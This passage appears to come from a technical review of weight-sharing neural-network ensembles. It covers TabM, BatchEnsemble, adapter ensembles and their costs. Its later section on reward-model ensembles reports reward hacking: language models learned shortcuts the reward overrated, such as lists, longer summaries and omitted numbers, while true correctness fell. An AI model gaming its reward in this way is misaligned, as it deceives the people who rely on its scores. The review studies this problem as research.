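The full TabM has the same structure as TabM-naive, so comparing them shows the effect of their starting values. TabM-naive starts every scaling vector with random signs. TabM does this only for the first one and starts the others at exactly 1, where they have no effect until training changes them. In an image BatchEnsemble whose scaling vectors started near 1 in every layer, the members hardly differed, but TabM's members differ from the first layer onwards.

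### Why sharing might help

Gorishniy and colleagues attribute the gain from weight sharing to *regularisation*, which limits how closely a model fits its training data so that it predicts new data better. A weight shared by 32 members cannot easily adapt to a quirk in the training data that helps only one of them.

Their training curves give some support. They trained TabM-mini with 32 members and with one, which is essentially a plain MLP, on four datasets. Both networks had three layers of 512 units and used no dropout, weight decay or early stopping. After the first few passes through the data, the plain MLP had a lower training loss than both TabM-mini's individual members and their average. At the same training loss, however, the average of the 32 members had a much lower test loss than the plain MLP.

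Sharing has other effects that could also help. It leaves fewer ReLU units inactive. On average over the 46 datasets, 29 per cent of the units in the one-member network output zero for every row in a sample of 2,048 training rows, compared with 14 per cent in the 32-member one. The shared weights also receive gradients from 32 members at each step, which resembles training with a larger batch, and TabM usually needed a higher learning rate than an MLP. The sequence of versions does not separate these effects from regularisation.

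If regularisation is the main reason, the benefit should shrink as the training set grows and overfitting declines. *TabPack* (Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and colleagues, 2026), a later method from the same group, allows a rough check. It trains 64 MLPs in parallel without sharing weights, each with random hyperparameters. After every pass through the data, it chooses the best combination of up to 32 members, which can include members saved from earlier passes. The paper reports test scores for 17 datasets, and the table counts how often each method had the better average. *Feature embeddings* turn each number in a row into a short vector before the first layer.

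| Comparison | First better | Second better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabM against one MLP, no embeddings | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| TabM against one MLP, with embeddings | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| TabM against TabPack, no embeddings | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| TabM against TabPack, with embeddings | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| TabPack choosing members during training against choosing them afterwards, with embeddings | 16 | 1 | 0 |

Without embeddings, TabM's shared weights did better than TabPack's unshared members on almost every dataset. Embeddings improved both methods on most datasets and brought them about level. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between seeds. TabM also had the advantage of up to 100 rounds of tuning on each dataset, while TabPack was not tuned. Tuning one set of hyperparameters for all of TabPack's members improved its average rank only slightly, from 1.6 to 1.4.

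TabPack beat TabM on four of five larger datasets, which had 1.1 to 13.6 million training rows. This fits the regularisation account and resembles Wen and colleagues' finding that BatchEnsemble matched a deep ensemble on small parts of CIFAR-10 but not on all of it. It is weak evidence, though, because TabM reused hyperparameters tuned on smaller versions of the same datasets. Gorishniy and colleagues suggest that TabPack may also have done well because a large validation set makes the selection of ensemble members more reliable.

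The last row of the table is relevant to the separately trained baseline's disadvantage. Training every network to its own stopping point and choosing members afterwards gave a worse ensemble on 16 of the 17 datasets, partly because there were fewer saved networks to choose from.

### Weak members with a strong average

TabM's members are poor predictors on their own. In the training curves, they had a higher test loss than the plain MLP at the same training loss, a sign of overfitting. Across the 46 datasets, even the best single member of a trained TabM was no better than a plain MLP.

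The difference between the members' average loss and the loss of their averaged prediction is evidence of diversity, because it would be zero if all 32 members made the same predictions. It equals the variance of the members' predictions for squared error and the Jensen gap for classification. A large difference on test data therefore means that the members make different errors, which partly cancel.

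This experiment shows that sharing weights does not inevitably produce the near-identical members found in some image networks. The result also contrasts with Abe and colleagues' finding that, for large image classifiers, stronger members mattered far more than diverse ones. The experiment does not show whether TabM's members differ as much as separate networks do, because it did not include TabM-packed.

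Gorishniy and colleagues built smaller ensembles from the members of trained TabMs, adding at each step the member that most improved the validation score. These ensembles had 8.8 members on average and performed only slightly worse than the full 32-member TabMs.

### How many members a network can hold

Gorishniy and colleagues tested how the number of members affects TabM by training models of different widths and depths on 17 datasets, tuning the learning rate separately for each number of members. Wider and deeper networks benefited from more members. Networks with layers of only 64 units, or with a single layer, tended to do worse. Too many members could also hurt performance. They suggest that weight sharing limits how many members can usefully share one network. A deep ensemble has no such limit, since adding a separate network doesn't affect the others.

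Choi and colleagues found the same limit when they varied the number of members in TabM on nine datasets. Sixteen members did about as well as 32, but 64 did worse on most datasets. On a forest-cover dataset, accuracy fell from 93.3 to about 86.4 per cent with 64 members, a relative drop of 7.4 per cent. They kept the other hyperparameters fixed, so a wider network or a different learning rate might have improved the results with 64. More members sometimes improved calibration even as accuracy fell. On a product-classification dataset, 64 members reduced the expected calibration error by 30 per cent and accuracy by 0.3 per cent.

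### Tests by other groups

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating, provides the strongest independent evidence on TabM's accuracy. It compared 16 models, including TabM-mini with feature embeddings, on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. The main alternatives to TabM were *gradient-boosted decision trees*, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

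Erickson and colleagues trained eight copies of nearly every model on different parts of the training data and averaged them. They also tried 201 hyperparameter configurations for each tunable model and combined the best into a weighted average. With this weighted averaging, the top three models were TabM, the boosted-tree library LightGBM and RealMLP, an MLP with a carefully designed training recipe. Without it, all three would have ranked below CatBoost, another boosted-tree library.

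Two ordinary MLPs, averaged in the same way, finished below the top four. TabM therefore also beat ensembles of separately trained plain networks, although those networks differed from TabM in other ways too. RealMLP finished in the top three, which shows that a well-trained network without weight-sharing members can come close to TabM when several copies are averaged.

Erickson and colleagues also found that validating on a single held-out set, as the TabM study did, favours models that already contain an ensemble. Much of TabM's lead over single networks may disappear when users average the predictions of several copies of each of those networks.

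*TabLoRA* (Luo and Xu, 2026) compared shared and separate weights more directly. Its 32 members use the same additive form that Choi and colleagues tested, W_i = W + A_i B_i^T, with ranks from 4 to 16 and a scaling factor on the correction. Each member also has its own output layer and a small module that modifies the input features before the first shared layer.

They compared this design with a single network and a full deep ensemble on 16 datasets, after ten rounds of tuning for each. The separate networks scored better on eight datasets and the shared ones on seven, and the two tied on the last after rounding. Both beat the single network. The shared version fell furthest behind on a small dataset of eating sounds, with 59.5 per cent accuracy against 62.0 for the separate networks.

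Removing the module that modifies the inputs lowered performance on 14 of the 16 datasets and raised the squared error on one regression dataset from 79 to 160. This agrees with the finding that TabM needs a private input vector in the first layer. In both designs, members seem to benefit most from receiving different versions of the features before any shared weights mix them. This benefit may also explain why Luo and Xu did well with additive corrections, although the additive members that Choi and colleagues trained became nearly identical.

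In these tests, TabM ran out of memory on a 24 GB graphics card for the five datasets with 2,000 or more features. Luo and Xu attribute this to TabM's feature embeddings, which are separate from its weight sharing. TabM beat their own method on seven of the 11 datasets where it did run.

LoMETab, the higher-rank version of TabM, had an average performance rank of 2.1 on 37 datasets, compared with 2.3 for TabM. Choi and colleagues do not regard this difference as evidence that LoMETab is better.

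### Uncertainty on small datasets

These benchmarks mostly measured accuracy or squared error. Blørstad and colleagues also tested uncertainty, on five tabular datasets and two time series. The datasets range from 397 months of electricity production to 48,842 census records. The tabular networks had two hidden layers of 32 units, and each ensemble had ten members. They trained every network for 500 passes with fixed hyperparameters and repeated each experiment five times.

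BatchEnsemble matched the deep ensemble on most scores. On California housing prices, the two had the same root-mean-square error (RMSE), but the deep ensemble had a slightly better NLL. On census data, used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, BatchEnsemble had the best accuracy, NLL and Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome). On a breast-cancer dataset and a set of speech sounds, most differences were within the standard errors.

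They also tested the networks outside the range of their training data. For each dataset, they found the two most influential numerical features and moved every row in the lowest or highest 2.5 per cent of either feature from the training set to the test set. About half of the test rows were therefore outside the training range. On the housing data, the RMSE rose from about 0.10 to 0.18 for BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble, but to 0.54 for MC dropout and a single network. On the census data, BatchEnsemble remained the best on every score.

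MC dropout never clearly beat BatchEnsemble overall, but it matched BatchEnsemble on several small datasets, including one on diabetes progression. The comparison favours weight sharing because none of the networks had weight decay or early stopping, so the separately trained ones may have overfitted, a problem that sharing seems to reduce.

### How scores can match when uncertainty does not

On the shifted housing data, BatchEnsemble had about a fifth of the deep ensemble's epistemic uncertainty, although their errors were about the same. The table gives the epistemic uncertainty for all five tabular datasets after the shift, measured as variance for the two regression tasks, housing and diabetes, and as entropy for the three classification tasks.

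| Shifted dataset | BatchEnsemble, epistemic | Deep ensemble, epistemic | MC dropout, epistemic | BatchEnsemble, total | Deep ensemble, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.073 | 0.386 | 0.176 | 0.111 | 0.417 |
| Diabetes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| Census income | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.277 | 0.253 |
| Breast cancer | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.034 | 0.023 |
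| Speech sounds | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.034 | 0.378 | 0.351 |

BatchEnsemble's epistemic uncertainty was lower than the deep ensemble's on two datasets, equal on one and higher on two. The difference was by far the largest on the housing data, but its direction did not hold across all datasets.

The scores can agree anyway because none of them measures epistemic uncertainty directly. RMSE depends only on the average prediction. NLL depends on the total variance as well, but it changes slowly when that variance changes. If a model's prediction misses by e and its total variance is v, the NLL for that input, leaving out a constant, is

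½ ln v + e²/(2v)

Suppose two models both miss by 0.1 on one input and by 0.6 on another. The first predicts a variance of 0.1 for both inputs, and the second predicts 0.4. The larger variance raises the second model's negative log-likelihood (NLL) by 0.66 on the accurate prediction and lowers it by 0.66 on the inaccurate one. Both models therefore have an average NLL of −0.23, although the second model's predicted variance is four times as large.

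The total variances on the housing data, 0.111 and 0.417, differ by nearly the same factor. An RMSE of 0.18 means a mean squared error of about 0.03, so both methods overestimated their uncertainty on average, the deep ensemble by a factor of more than ten. More epistemic uncertainty is therefore not always better. The deep ensemble still had the better NLL, so it probably gave its largest variances to the rows with the largest errors.

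The classification scores use only the averaged probabilities, so they don't measure how a method's uncertainty divides into epistemic and aleatoric parts. On the census data, the deep ensemble had more than three times BatchEnsemble's epistemic uncertainty. Its total uncertainty was still lower, because BatchEnsemble's members were individually less confident.

Blørstad and colleagues also sorted the test rows from most to least certain and measured the error on the most certain ones. This measure depends only on the order of the rows, so dividing every uncertainty by four would not change it. BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble did about equally well, and both ranked the housing rows better than MC dropout or a single network did. BatchEnsemble was therefore a good substitute for the deep ensemble when ranking predictions by difficulty, but anyone who flags unfamiliar inputs with a fixed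 threshold of epistemic uncertainty would need to set it separately for each method.

### Forecasting with GRUBE

For time series, Blørstad and colleagues built BatchEnsemble into a gated recurrent unit to make GRUBE. They tested it on the monthly electricity data and on ten years of daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne, training on the first 80 per cent of each series and testing on the rest.

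Each forecast covers five steps, and uncertainty builds up because later predictions depend on earlier ones. GRUBE accounts for this by sampling:

1. A member reads the last 12 values and predicts a mean and a variance for the next one.
2. The program draws a random value from that distribution and feeds it back to the member as if it were a real observation.
3. The member continues in this way for all five steps, which gives one possible future.
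4. The program repeats this many times for every member, and the mean and variance over all the simulated futures become the forecast.

GRUBE had the lowest error and NLL on both series, with the deep ensemble close behind. MC dropout and a single network had the largest errors. On the temperature data, the single network's error was larger on its most confident forecasts. GRUBE had the lowest error at every level of confidence.

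Blørstad and colleagues suggest that rescaling at every time step lets members learn different patterns over time, while the shared weights make training more stable. They did not test this directly, but when they removed the members' vectors from some of the unit's three weight matrices, no reduced version consistently matched the full one. The electricity test set covers only about 80 months, so the results are limited evidence about forecasting in general.

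### Which vectors are needed

GRUBE needed all its vectors, and Blørstad and colleagues found a similar pattern in the tabular networks they tested in the same study. No smaller combination of input vectors, output vectors and biases consistently matched the full set. This seems to contradict the results for TabM-mini, which did well with a single vector per member.

The two tests removed different parameters. Each member of TabM-mini keeps its own output layer, while Blørstad and colleagues removed one or two kinds of vector throughout a network with layers of 32 units. In a network that small, private parameters make up a large share of the total, since two layers share 1,024 weights between them and ten members add 960 parameters of their own. Gorishniy and colleagues also tuned each version separately, whereas Blørstad and colleagues used the same settings for all.

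Another experiment used a ten-layer network to learn a synthetic function with many peaks and valleys, and varied how many of the last layers had private vectors for each member. Results were significantly worse with fewer than eight such layers and best with all ten. Members that share all of their early layers start to differ only late in the network, which seems to be too late for this task.

### Whether convolution explains the conflict with images

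Blørstad and colleagues suggest that BatchEnsemble does badly on images because convolutional networks already reuse each filter across the whole image, which makes it hard for ensemble members to differ. They point out that this cannot explain all the results of Zamyatin and colleagues, who found nearly identical members in a fully connected network trained on MNIST digits.

One result from Luo and Xu supports the suggestion. They treated the pixels of CIFAR-100 images as columns in a table and trained fully connected networks on them. A single network reached 23.4 per cent accuracy, the shared ensemble 30.7 and the separate networks 31.1. Without convolution, the shared ensemble therefore achieved 94 per cent of the separate networks' gain on image data. However, Luo and Xu's method differs from BatchEnsemble in its corrections and input module, and the networks were far less accurate than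 convolutional ones.

Other evidence suggests that diversity depends on how the members are initialized rather than on convolution. Fredsgaard and Schmidt trained a convolutional BatchEnsemble whose members were more diverse than a deep ensemble's when the vectors were initialized with random signs. Choi and colleagues found that members trained on tabular data with a small starting scale disagreed on only about 1 per cent of rows.

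Network size does not explain the conflict either. The MNIST network had hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, close to the 32 and 32 that Blørstad and colleagues used successfully. The number of private parameters does not explain it, since TabM-mini works well with very few. Different starting values might. Blørstad and colleagues used random signs, as TabM does at the first layer, while the MNIST members started from values around 1. Training the same MNIST network from both starts would test this.

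The image results suggest that starting values explain an ensemble's diversity better than its accuracy. On tabular data, weight sharing can also help by reducing overfitting. A BatchEnsemble trained on a small, noisy table can match independently trained networks even if its members differ less, because the independent networks overfit more. This advantage may be much smaller for a large image classifier trained on plenty of data.

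## Separate output layers and adapters on one shared network

People rarely train a large model from scratch more than once, so the members of a large-model ensemble usually share one pretrained network, the *body*. Each member adds a small part, either an output layer that takes the body's final features as input or a set of adapters that change the computation inside the body. Both designs usually freeze the shared weights, so training one member does not affect the others, unlike in BatchEnsemble, where all members update the shared weights. But any error in the body affects every member.

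### Several output layers on one body

Let φ(x) be the body's final features for an input x, a list of d numbers. In a classifier with C classes, member i has its own C by d weight matrix W_i and its own biases b_i, and predicts

p_i(x) = softmax(W_i φ(x) + b_i)

The ensemble averages the predictions p_i, and the shared body runs only once per input. With 512 features and ten classes, each output layer has 5,130 parameters, so 32 of them have 164,160, about 1.5 per cent of the parameters in a ResNet-18.

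Plain output layers end up almost identical. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis and Spadon (2026) trained 32 of them on frozen image classifiers, using the same data but different random starts. They measured diversity as one minus the average absolute cosine similarity between members' weights, so diversity is 1 when the weights are at right angles. Diversity was 0.037 on a small convolutional network and 0.038 on a Wide ResNet-10-4.

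They attribute the collapse to gradients that the members share through the body, but a frozen body receives no gradients. The fixed features are a likelier cause. The cross-entropy loss of a single linear layer on fixed features is convex, so training pulls every random start towards the same solution.

Gillis and Spadon first tried penalizing the average squared cosine between members' weights. This raised weight diversity to 0.981 and 0.970, but members with very different weights can still make the same predictions. For example, suppose the second of two features is always close to zero on familiar images, and two members give a class the weights (1, 5) and (1, −0.2). The weights are orthogonal, because 1 × 1 + 5 × (−0.2) = 0, yet on familiar images both members output roughly the first feature. They differ noticeably only on unfamiliar images where the second feature is large. This may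 be why orthogonal weights improved the detection of unfamiliar images while the members still agreed on familiar ones.

Their second method acts on the activations from which each member computes its prediction:

1. Give each member a small extra layer that turns the body's features into D numbers, followed by its own classification layer.
2. For a batch of N images, put all k members' numbers side by side in a matrix Z with N rows and kD columns, and subtract each column's mean.
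3. Add a penalty to the usual loss, with a weight of 0.5:

penalty = ‖ZᵀZ/N − I‖² / (kD)

Here I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. ZᵀZ/N contains the variance of each column of Z and the covariance of each pair of columns. The penalty is zero when every column has variance 1 and every pair has covariance 0, so one member's numbers cannot duplicate another's.

Orthogonal weights had no effect in this two-layer design, because a member's second layer can undo the differences in its first. On MNIST, the diversity of the members' activations, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.015 with or without orthogonal weights. The covariance penalty raised it to 0.520.

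Gillis and Spadon then compared ten members of each kind with a deep ensemble of ten small convolutional networks. They trained on five of the CIFAR-10 classes. For unfamiliar images, they used the other five classes, which are closer to the training data, and house numbers, which are further from it.

| Ten members, five CIFAR-10 classes | Variance of predictions (× 10⁻³) | ECE | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
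|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 0.119 | 0.623 | 0.723 |
| Output layers, orthogonal weights | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.644 | 0.679 |
| Output layers, covariance penalty | 9.3 | 0.090 | 0.591 | 0.605 |
| Deep ensemble | 22.1 | 0.035 | 0.666 | 0.672 |

The covariance penalty recovered 42 per cent of the deep ensemble's variance and closed a little under half of the calibration gap between the orthogonal layers and the deep ensemble. But it was worse than a single network at detecting unfamiliar images, so the members disagreed more, but not on the images where disagreement would have helped. On MNIST, the same penalty gave twice the deep ensemble's variance and a worse ECE. The penalty largely determines how much the members disagree, so high variance is weak evidence that they capture the shared network's uncertainty.

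Detection of unfamiliar inputs improved with a better shared network. On a ResNet-18 with 94 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, 32 plain output layers had an AUROC of 0.812 on unfamiliar images similar to the training data and 0.858 on dissimilar ones. Orthogonal weights raised these to 0.843 and 0.892, and the covariance penalty raised them to 0.858 and 0.912. The simplest baseline, the single network's highest class probability, scored 0.859 and 0.909, about the same as the best output-layer ensemble. On text features from a frozen DistilBERT, a small language model, the covariance penalty scored 0.752 on unfamiliar documents similar to the training data, below the 0.773 for orthogonal weights.

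Gillis and Spadon conclude that whether restored diversity helps detection depends on the quality of the features. In the extreme case, the body gives an unfamiliar image x′ the same features as a familiar image x, so that φ(x′) = φ(x). Each output layer then makes the same prediction for both images, and the members disagree no more about x′ than about x, however diverse their weights are.

### Low-rank adapters

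Adapters can change the features themselves. In *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which researchers developed for cheap fine-tuning of language models, member i uses the matrix

W_i = W + A_i B_i^T

This is the additive form from the tabular studies, with a small rank, but W is now a frozen pretrained matrix. The layer computes Wx + A_i(B_i^T x) without building W_i. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 8, each member adds 12,288 parameters, or 2.1 per cent of the 589,824 in W.

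These additive members became nearly identical when Choi and colleagues trained them from scratch together with W. If W is frozen instead, updates to each member's adapters depend only on that member's gradients. In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) built such an ensemble from a pretrained vision transformer, with adapters only in its attention layers. Training the shared weights along with the adapters made the results worse.

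They compared it with an ensemble of full copies, each fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained network. Because these copies share a starting point, they are not strictly a deep ensemble. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The ensembles have 16 members on CIFAR-100 and on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion photographs, and four on iNaturalist, a set of 675,170 photographs of 5,089 species.

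| Data | One full copy | Ensemble of full copies | One adapted network | Ensemble of adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 79.6 | 82.5 |
| HAM10000 | 84.1 | 85.8 | 83.2 | 88.0 |
| iNaturalist | 42.6 | 49.6 | 47.7 | 49.3 |

The reasons for the adapters' results differ between datasets. On CIFAR-100, averaging added about three points to both kinds of ensemble, so the adapters led because each adapted network was more accurate. On HAM10000, averaging added 4.8 points to the adapted networks and 1.7 to the full copies, which suggests that the adapted members were more diverse. The pattern reversed on iNaturalist, where averaging added 1.6 points to the adapted networks and 7.0 to the full copies.

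Direct measurements on HAM10000 support the second reading. The adapted members disagreed with one another more often than the full copies did. Their adapters also added strong new directions to the weight matrices, and these were nearly at right angles from one member to the next. The full copies stayed close to the pretrained weights. However, Mühlematter and colleagues split HAM10000 by image, so photographs of the same lesion can appear in both the training and test sets.

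A weak baseline may explain some of the adapters' lead on CIFAR-100. The single fine-tuned transformer reached 76.6 per cent, whereas a single transformer with larger-scale pretraining reached 92.15 per cent in the study by Gabetni and colleagues. BatchEnsemble matched a single network in that study but fell to 68.8 per cent in this one. An ensemble of separate output layers reached 73.4 per cent, which Mühlematter and colleagues attribute to its small number of trainable parameters.

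Adapters also improved the predicted probabilities. On CIFAR-100, the adapter ensemble had an NLL of 0.587, against 0.745 for the 16 full copies. About half of this improvement came from adaptation itself, since a single adapted network had an NLL of 0.671. That network also detected house numbers better than the full copies, with an AUROC of 0.859 against 0.748, and the adapter ensemble raised this to 0.899. Averaging worsened the ECE from 0.014 to 0.035 because the adapted networks were already underconfident, but temperature scaling corrected this.

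However, full copies were slightly more accurate on a dataset of environmental sounds and on a film-review sentiment task that used a language model as the body.

### How much shared training costs a language-model ensemble

Copies fine-tuned from one pretrained network are a lenient standard, because they too diverge only at the end. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, used families of language models that developers had pretrained several times with different seeds. They split a typical member's avoidable loss into two parts:

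average member loss − E = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − E)

E is the loss that would remain even if the model knew the true probabilities of the next word. The first part on the right is the gain from averaging, called visible because it comes from disagreement between members. The second is invisible because it comes from errors the members share. If the members' average loss is 1.2, the ensemble's loss is 1.1, and E is 0.8, then only 0.1 of the avoidable 0.4 is visible.

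Both parts of the avoidable loss shrink as models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster. According to the fitted curves for one model family, a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the visible part by 31 per cent and the invisible part by 42 per cent. Independent ensembles therefore remove a larger share of the avoidable loss in larger models, although the exact share depends on an estimate of E.

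Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained small character-level models that shared the first part of their training and then continued with different data orders. The models disagreed less as the shared part grew, following a predictable curve. They infer that adapter ensembles, which branch only after pretraining, miss more of the uncertainty than independently trained ones. The LoRA-Ensemble results are compatible with this because both kinds of ensemble there branched after pretraining.

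Design choices can recover some diversity. In *POETS* (2026), which trains several language-model policies on one shared network, raising the rank of the last-layer adapters from 16 to 256 steadily increased the Jensen–Shannon divergence between members. Ranks of 128 and 256 also gave the best optimisation results. Each member gives every training sample a random weight from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so it ignores about 37 per cent of the samples. Without these weights, the members were less diverse. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling the data reduced accuracy, but their networks already had different random initialisations.

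### Reward models with different pretraining seeds

*Reward models* are the most severe test of ensembles whose members share a network body. A reward model scores a language model's answers after training on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the language model learns to produce it, which researchers call *reward hacking*. An ensemble helps only if some members do not make the same error.

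Reward-model ensembles often use the output-layer design. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes one built on Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters. The developers partly trained one reward model, attached nine more output layers, froze the rest of the network and trained only the ten output layers. Each has 2,048 weights, so the ensemble has 20,480 trainable parameters.

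The usual loss makes these layers prone to the same collapse as plain classifiers. If a reward is w · φ, where w is the member's weights, the loss for a pair of answers depends only on w · (φ₊ − φ₋), where φ₊ and φ₋ are the features of the better and worse answers. This is logistic regression on fixed features, which is again convex. To make members less likely to converge to one solution, *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such methods, uses small multilayer networks as heads and penalises each for moving away from its random initial weights.

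Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much an ensemble loses when its members start from the same pretrained network. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. One kind of ensemble combined five models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds, and the other combined five with different pretraining seeds. All the models were full networks that shared no weights after training, so even members of the first kind could differ more from one another than output layers or adapters on a frozen body.

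The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but they often picked different answers when there were many to choose from. In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With 64 candidate summaries and the largest reward models, two models with the same pretraining seed picked the same summary 43 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for two models with different pretraining seeds.

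The model that chose the summaries gave them an average score of 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run gave them 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. If the last figure is the most accurate, the choosing model overrated the summaries by 0.53, and the models from the same run had inherited more than half of that error from their shared pretraining.

The next table shows how often the chosen answer beat an ordinary answer from the same language model, as judged by a larger reward model. Each ensemble averages the scores of five members. The last column gives the gain from different fine-tuning seeds as a share of the gain from different pretraining seeds.

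| Task | Reward-model size | One model (%) | Five fine-tuning seeds (%) | Five pretraining seeds (%) | Share of the gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 42 |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 38 |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 43 |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 56 |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 52 |
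| Dialogue | 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 70 |

Varying only the fine-tuning seed gave about two fifths of the gain on summaries and at least half on dialogue. The gap between ensembles with and without shared pretraining was larger for medium-sized reward models than for the largest ones. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summariser against the reward models with little restraint, ensembles of medium-sized models scored 1.56 with shared pretraining and 2.04 without it, compared with 1.43 for a single model. With the largest reward models, the scores were 2.36 and 2.37, compared with 1.73. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share their errors. A second judge without that training found more reward hacking.

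Even different pretraining seeds did not remove the errors. After training for helpfulness, about half of the ensemble-trained model's answers were lists, compared with only 8 per cent of the preferred answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case all five members rewarded the same shortcut, so their average did too.

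### Why shared errors survive averaging

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out the arithmetic. Suppose each of k reward models has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the sum contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives

variance of the average error = σ² [1/k + (k − 1)ρ/k]

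With five models, the variance is 0.2σ² if their errors are independent and 0.6σ² if ρ is 0.5. At that correlation, even a hundred models reduce it only to 0.505σ². Adding models can never reduce the variance below that of 1/ρ independent models, which is two in this case.

Selecting the highest-scoring answer increases the error left after averaging, because an answer can win by being overrated. For N candidates with zero-mean, normally distributed errors, the winner is overrated on average by at most √(2v ln N), where v is the variance of the averaged error. If σ is the standard deviation of one model's error and ρ is the correlation between models' errors, the bound with 64 candidates is 2.9σ for one model, 1.3σ for five independent models and 2.2σ for five models with ρ = 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models cannot lower the bound below 2.0σ.

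The spread of the scores cannot reveal an error that all the models share. Each model's score is the true quality plus a shared error c plus the model's own error u_i. The differences between models depend only on the u_i, because c cancels. Scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 are equally consistent with an answer of quality 2 and an answer of quality 0 that all three models overrate by about 2. Afrin and Shihab prove that internal scores alone cannot separate these cases, so telling them apart requires checking the answers by other means.

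A pretrained body is a source of c. Output layers on it receive the same features, and adapters or fine-tuned copies start from the same representations and learn from the same preferences. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, as such an ensemble grows, the language model trained on the average reward approaches the one that would result from the expected reward over all possible training runs, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Ensembling therefore solves the problem if that expected reward equals the true one, but if every run inherits a bias from the body, a larger ensemble converges to the biased reward.

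Adapters may still be better than output layers alone because they can change the features. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that an earlier comparison found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear output layers. Ensembles of fully separate networks can also be exploited. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems with the average judgement of four models from different families as its reward. This reward was smoother than a single judge's, but with longer training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. One of the four judges was the language model in training, which may have made the reward easier to exploit.

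The choice of shared network may matter more than the choice of ensemble method. *RewardUQ* found that model size and initialisation affected accuracy and calibration most, and that most earlier studies would have benefited from different design choices. Most had started from general-purpose language models, though they could have started from models already tuned to score answers.

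## Memory, training time, prediction time and the rival of one larger network

Researchers call weight-sharing ensembles efficient, which can mean that they need less memory, less training time or less prediction time. Most methods reduce only one or two of these and leave the rest close to what a deep ensemble needs. A phone app is usually short of memory, whereas a web service that answers millions of requests spends most of its computing budget on predictions, so the same method can suit one and be useless to the other.

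### Memory

BatchEnsemble stores far fewer parameters than a deep ensemble. At four bytes per parameter, the four-member ResNet-18 that Zamyatin and colleagues trained takes 45 megabytes as a BatchEnsemble and 179 as a deep ensemble. The difference is trivial on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, but it grows with the size of the network. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a language model with seven billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes, and four copies take 56.

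Weight sharing also saves memory in large ensembles of small networks. Across Gorishniy and colleagues' 46 tabular datasets, TabM with 32 members had 1.4 million parameters on average, and a single MLP had 1.0 million. They tuned the two separately, so part of the difference comes from the width and depth that suited each. Thirty-two separate MLPs of the average size would have 32 million parameters.

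Besides the weights, training requires storing every layer's outputs for each row of the batch until the gradients are computed, and ensemble members cannot share these outputs. A BatchEnsemble that repeats each batch for four members therefore stores four sets of outputs. A deep ensemble whose networks train one after another stores only one set at a time, so BatchEnsemble can need more working memory during training even though it stores fewer weights. This is why Dusenberry and colleagues kept the total number of rows fixed as they added members.

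The number of weights MIMO adds depends on the size of the input, because its first layer takes all the members' inputs side by side. This adds few weights for photographs with three colour channels. Gorishniy and colleagues rejected MIMO for tabular data, where the first layer can become very large. With 32 members and 1,000 features, each turned into 32 numbers by a feature embedding, the layer would have 1,024,000 inputs. With 512 units, it would need 524 million weights, compared with 16 million for the same layer in a BatchEnsemble.

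### Training time

Zamyatin and colleagues timed the training of each method on one graphics card, including evaluation on the validation and test images.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, four members | Parameters (millions) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 11.17 | 15 |
| MC dropout | 11.17 | 18 |
| BatchEnsemble | 11.22 | 61 |
| Deep ensemble | 44.71 | 75 |

BatchEnsemble took 19 per cent less time to train than the deep ensemble and had 75 per cent fewer parameters. It took four times as long to train as the single network, as expected if the card had no spare capacity and each member trained on every image. MC dropout used a network trained without dropout, so its three extra minutes probably come from the four passes during evaluation.

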